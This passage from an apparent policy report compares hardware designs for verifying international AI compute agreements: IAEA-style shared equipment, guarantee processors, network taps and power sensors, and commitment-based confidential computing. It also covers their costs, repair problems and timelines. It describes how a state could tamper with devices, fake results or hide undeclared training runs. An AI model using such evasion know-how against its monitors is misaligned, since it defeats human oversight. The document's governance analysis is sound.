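- After checking the equipment, the IAEA puts it under seal. The operator can reach it only with an inspector present, and IAEA staff do all the maintenance on security-critical parts. This saves the operator some expense but can complicate repairs.
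- Upgrades and software changes need the IAEA's approval in advance. A large change may also need a new security review, in which the reviewers treat the operator as the attacker and assume that the state is helping.
- The operator usually can't see all the data immediately. The IAEA may hold some of it back until the operator has submitted its declaration, so that the agency can reach an independent conclusion.

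These terms would be awkward for cyberdefense. A company that finds a flaw in its servers wants to install the fix quickly, and one that suspects an intruder needs its logs at once. Tolk and colleagues advise that joint use may be unsuitable if delays in receiving data cause the operator significant problems. By that standard, an intrusion alarm is a poor candidate for joint use, less suitable than a power meter.

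Sharing equipment also creates risks for inspectors. Finch and colleagues point out that operators know how well the equipment performs and have direct access to its data, which could make cheating easier. Others may also doubt that the IAEA's conclusions are independent. The presentation therefore focuses on a use where these problems would be small, in plants that seal spent nuclear fuel into canisters for permanent burial. Cranes and transporters there could record each item's mass and movement, which inspectors need to know and operators are unlikely to consider secret.

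Adding the protections late is expensive. Tolk and colleagues describe a plant whose builders ran long cables from the sensors to the electronics without tamper-indicating conduit, a casing that shows signs of tampering. Workers later had to install several hundred meters of it, along with sealed junction boxes for inspectors to check. Placing the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work, because digitally signed data can safely travel over unprotected cables. At one or more sites, signed data crosses the host country's own network and is stored on its computers.

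Sandia's Enhanced Data Authentication System uses digital signatures to let inspectors share an instrument that the operator controls. It branches off the signal close to the operator's sensor and sends inspectors an authenticated, byte-for-byte copy, while the operator continues to use the original. Finch and colleagues report a field test at Springfields in Britain. The operator gets its data without delay, but the inspectors still have to trust the sensor. This is the nuclear arrangement that most resembles a network tap on an AI cluster.

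### Forden's two devices

Forden's proposal covered both nuclear command and electronic identity checks for warheads. Hackers might target encryption keys stored in a military computer, so Forden suggested that each warhead generate its own key whenever it needed one, using an unclonable circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF). Inspectors could also use PUFs to confirm a warhead's identity.

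Forden's design puts two PUF devices in each warhead, although one could in theory do both jobs. The treaty partner would help develop and produce the accounting device, because it would otherwise have little reason to trust the device. The command device protects launch codes, which no state would let a rival access. Forden writes that separating the two "completely removes any possibility" of the partner reaching a launch code during manufacture. That is a strong claim for a concept that Forden acknowledges still needs research, including on whether PUFs remain stable over a warhead's lifetime. Even so, a state that has to let a rival help make a device is right to keep its most dangerous secrets out of it.

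The principle only partly fits AI hardware. The nearest equivalent of a launch code is the key that decrypts a model's weights, and an owner has good reason to keep that key out of any device a rival helped make. Inspectors can count warheads without learning anything about launch codes, but many AI rules concern the model itself. To check how a developer trained a model, a device needs some access to the weights or to the traffic between chips, and the owner's security is meant to protect both. States can therefore separate the two uses completely when they count chips or measure power consumption, but separation is harder when they check what the chips compute.

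### The guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are the most developed proposal for a combined device. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip, or a group of them, in a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small, ideally open-source computer that can see the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip. It would encrypt data leaving the enclosure so that only approved devices could read it, which protects the owner's weights from thieves. It would also sign claims for a verifier about the chip's work, such as receipts that add up to a total amount of computation. An optional function would block work that broke an agreed rule. Petrie and colleagues argue that without the blocking function, the devices would give states no new coercive power.

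In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favor a design called an interlock, in which all data entering or leaving the enclosure must pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read. The processor can then monitor the work even if the inside of the AI chip can't be trusted. They think the most promising place for the processor is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. Some companies already replace this component with their own version, so adding a guarantee processor there would be easier than redesigning an AI chip.

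A device on the main data path has to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power encryption would need on an H100. The GPU can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbors, each byte takes about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate, and the GPU can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. The share is:

$$\frac{900 \times 10^{9} \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.034$$

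Encrypting all of this traffic would therefore take about 3 percent of the GPU's computing power, or extra circuits to do that work. Many owners would probably accept that for better security. But the figure covers only encryption, and Ansari says it is an open engineering question how much passing all of a chip's traffic through the guarantee processor would reduce performance.

The combined device also has to withstand several kinds of attacker. According to Petrie and Aarne, a thief who wants a model's weights may need to compromise only one device, so protecting an owner requires every device to be hard to break. A state that wanted to hide a large training run would have to tamper with many devices, so verification requires only that tampering leave evidence. Enforcement requires devices that disable the AI chip when someone opens them, because a state that had openly abandoned the treaty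 would not care about leaving evidence. An owner who only wanted to protect its weights would gain little from this feature.

Combining the uses also creates a new danger for the owner. A state that helped design the device could hide a weakness in it and later use it to sabotage a rival's chips. Petrie and Aarne mention both open disruption and subtle errors that slow AI development. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure.

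Petrie and colleagues expect the technology to be used first for ordinary security. Early versions might combine existing confidential computing with a custom network component, and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical protection. Governments could then require it for sensitive uses such as exported chips. If the major powers later wanted an agreement, they could use the installed devices temporarily while their experts reviewed the design, took samples apart, and then designed a new, internationally approved version. So even under this plan, the commercial device would not be the final treaty device. States would have years of experience with the technology by then, but they would still have to pay for a second generation.

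### Monitors outside the chip

Baker and colleagues argue for separate devices, partly because AI chip designers put performance first. Better security may also delay a chip's release or require a different supplier. One hardware security expert told them it is "very difficult" to convince companies that security may reduce performance.

The verifier would compare traffic samples from network taps with the traffic that the declared work should produce. Analog sensors, which measure things like power use, could reveal other signs of undeclared work, such as declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and detailed measurements that do not match the declaration.

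Sensors cannot show that the declared jobs are genuine. To check this, the verifier could rerun random segments of the training on a trusted cluster and see whether the results roughly match. Baker and colleagues note that a prover might be able to fake some of these results, so the verifier would need further tests.

The owner still has to let this equipment into its data center, where a badly designed device could be used to spy on the work or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states use the same simple, open design, scan the devices and keep them off the internet. Keeping them offline makes it hard for a device to send secrets out and for the verifier to send a harmful command to many devices at once.

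In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn that very detailed readings from a power sensor could leak data from a GPU, even one that uses confidential computing. They consider averaged readings much safer, but averages give the verifier less information. Two states would probably have to negotiate how often each sensor could take a reading.

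The main weakness of separate monitors is that they are imprecise, because they have to infer from outside what a chip is doing. Baker and colleagues say that several of the necessary methods are incomplete, and that this approach suits agreements where a small amount of undeclared work is not a major concern. If the measurements left 5 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster unexplained, the gap would be 5,000 chips, enough to count as large-scale use under Baker and colleagues' definition. The problem will probably get worse as algorithms become more efficient.

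Taps also conflict with good cyberdefense. They are useful only if the owner shares the key or leaves the traffic unencrypted, which machines like the Vera Rubin NVL72 are designed to avoid. A guarantee processor avoids the conflict because it can examine the data and then encrypt it itself. This is probably the strongest technical argument for a combined device. Analog sensors also avoid the conflict, since they never read the traffic.

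### Committing to data without revealing it

Harack and colleagues describe two approaches to "verifiable confidential computing". Ideally, this would keep an owner's data completely private while letting the owner prove that all of its computing followed the rules. Both approaches depend on cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix a piece of data without revealing it. The process works roughly as follows:

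1. While the prover's data center runs, its hardware produces commitments to the code and data it uses.
2. The verifier receives the commitments but not the data.
3. The prover later supplies the data to a neutral data center that both states have built and secured together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the earlier commitments, so the prover cannot substitute something more innocent.
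5. The same computers run the verifier's secret tests and release only the results.

One approach produces the commitments with the confidential computing features of the AI chips, so the same hardware protects the owner and provides evidence to the verifier. The other adds new equipment to the network, which makes commitments to all the traffic that passes through it. Harack and colleagues suggest using both in parallel because they would rest on different roots of trust, so a flaw in the AI chips would not affect the network equipment. Using both would cost more, and the network approach still needs research on its difficulty, cost and timing.

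Harack and colleagues also consider whether states could do without a jointly trusted device. The prover and verifier would each install a device of their own design, and both devices would compute commitments to the same traffic. Only the prover's device would copy the traffic itself, and a mismatch between the commitments would alert both sides. A third party could supply another device as an additional check. Neither side would have to rely on its rival's hardware. But the verifier's device would have to process the prover's traffic to compute the commitments, so the prover would need to be sure that it sent out nothing but those commitments.

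Both approaches would increase the owner's security risks. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that verification needs a fairly continuous flow of information, which gives attackers more ways in. They hope the extra scrutiny might leave a data center more secure than it would otherwise be. That is possible, but they also write that no civilian AI data center is thought to be secure against serious attacks by a capable state. A neutral data center that handled both countries' most valuable models would be an unusually attractive target.

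### Security, repair and cost

The choice between designs depends on what the parties most need:

| | Features on the AI chip | Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Separate taps and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for the owner | Good against remote intruders | Adds encryption and physical protection, but a hidden flaw could stop the chips | Little direct benefit, and taps may need unencrypted traffic |
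| Assurance for the verifier | Most detailed, if the chip is trustworthy | Detailed, with less need to trust the AI chip | Less precise, but independent of the chip's maker |
| Retrofit | By firmware update, if the existing chip is secure enough | Possible through the network component | Easiest, except for the most thorough taps |
| Repair | Close to normal | Difficult, because opening the enclosure can count as tampering | Close to normal for the AI servers |
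| Cost | Low for existing features, very high if states have to replace the chips | Development, new hardware and possibly spare chips | Up to one monitor per chip, plus a trusted cluster |

Repair could be the hardest of these problems for a combined device. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. A data center with so many faults could not leave all of its machines sealed for years, even though not every interruption requires someone to open a server.

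The size of the enclosure makes a large difference. If each chip has a probability *p* of needing a repair during a year, and faults are independent, the chance that an enclosure with *n* chips will need opening is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each chip has an illustrative 5 percent chance of needing repair, the chance of having to open an enclosure is about 34 percent when it holds eight chips and about 98 percent when it holds a rack of 72. Yet Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design, because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. They suggest adding spare chips so that a sealed machine can keep working after a few failures. This would be easier in a rack like the NVL72 than in Google's grid-like clusters, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

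Separate monitors avoid most of this trouble, but states would need many of them. Monitoring the 4 million H100s in Baker and colleagues' replacement estimate would take about 56,000 devices at one per 72 chips, and precise monitoring could take one per chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that the sensors could be simple and not interfere with the chips' work.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess what developers might tolerate for the guarantee processor, but don't estimate its price. They put the limit at typically a 1 to 2 percent increase in the cost of a data center, rising to 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent with strong support from leaders. For a $10 billion data center, those limits would be $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. The design therefore depends heavily on politics, since an enclosure with plenty of spare chips might be affordable under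 a treaty but not as a commercial security product.

Owners have more reason to install a combined device voluntarily, because it gives them some protection. A separate monitor offers them little except a way to prove compliance, so states would probably have to require it or pay for it. But a state could remove a separate monitor when a treaty ends without having to replace the security its data center relied on.

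### Readiness of the complete systems

Ansari's survey found that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature, which helps explain why no design is ready. The guarantee processor, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and enclaves strong enough for governance all still need research and development.

The survey has no separate entry for network taps, so its finding applies mainly to on-chip and combined designs. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about separate equipment. They think engineers might design, build and deploy off-chip devices with as little as several months of focused work, partly because these devices do not need the most advanced chip factories. New on-chip features would take several years. They expect a serious effort could make rules on data-center computing verifiable within a few years.

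Several months may be realistic for a first sensor but seems too short for a complete system. Baker and colleagues list the analysis of tapped data as an unsolved problem, and building trusted clusters would take more work. Approval could also be slow, since reviews of IAEA equipment can take several years. Even if states installed power meters quickly, they could take years to agree on what the readings proved.

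Petrie and Aarne give two timelines for the guarantee processor:

- A retrofitted version could be in use within two to four years if it proves easy to integrate with modern hardware. They made this estimate in April 2025, for a project costing $10 million to $100 million.
- A version built into AI chips would take about one to four years to add to all the leading designs. Older chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers started in January 2027, they would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

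The roadmap divides the retrofitted version into a tamper-evident enclosure, the guarantee processor, a reliable record of what the chips computed, and software that checks the record against the rules. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for these parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The enclosure accounts for only two to ten of those person-years, because the project would adapt existing seals, locks and cameras. Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. If companies don't, the treaty project will have to develop it.

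Petrie and Aarne wanted the devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they could go into the huge data centers that companies planned to build by 2030. That target now looks unachievable, because in April 2026 Ansari still rated the design as needing research and development. Every data center that opens without the devices is another that states would have to retrofit, which strengthens the case for monitors that work with existing chips.

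Some parts of these systems already work. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power in detail from outside the chip, and Google's Gemini pilot has tested a proprietary model privately. States could begin similar tests on a trusted cluster before deciding what to install in every data center.
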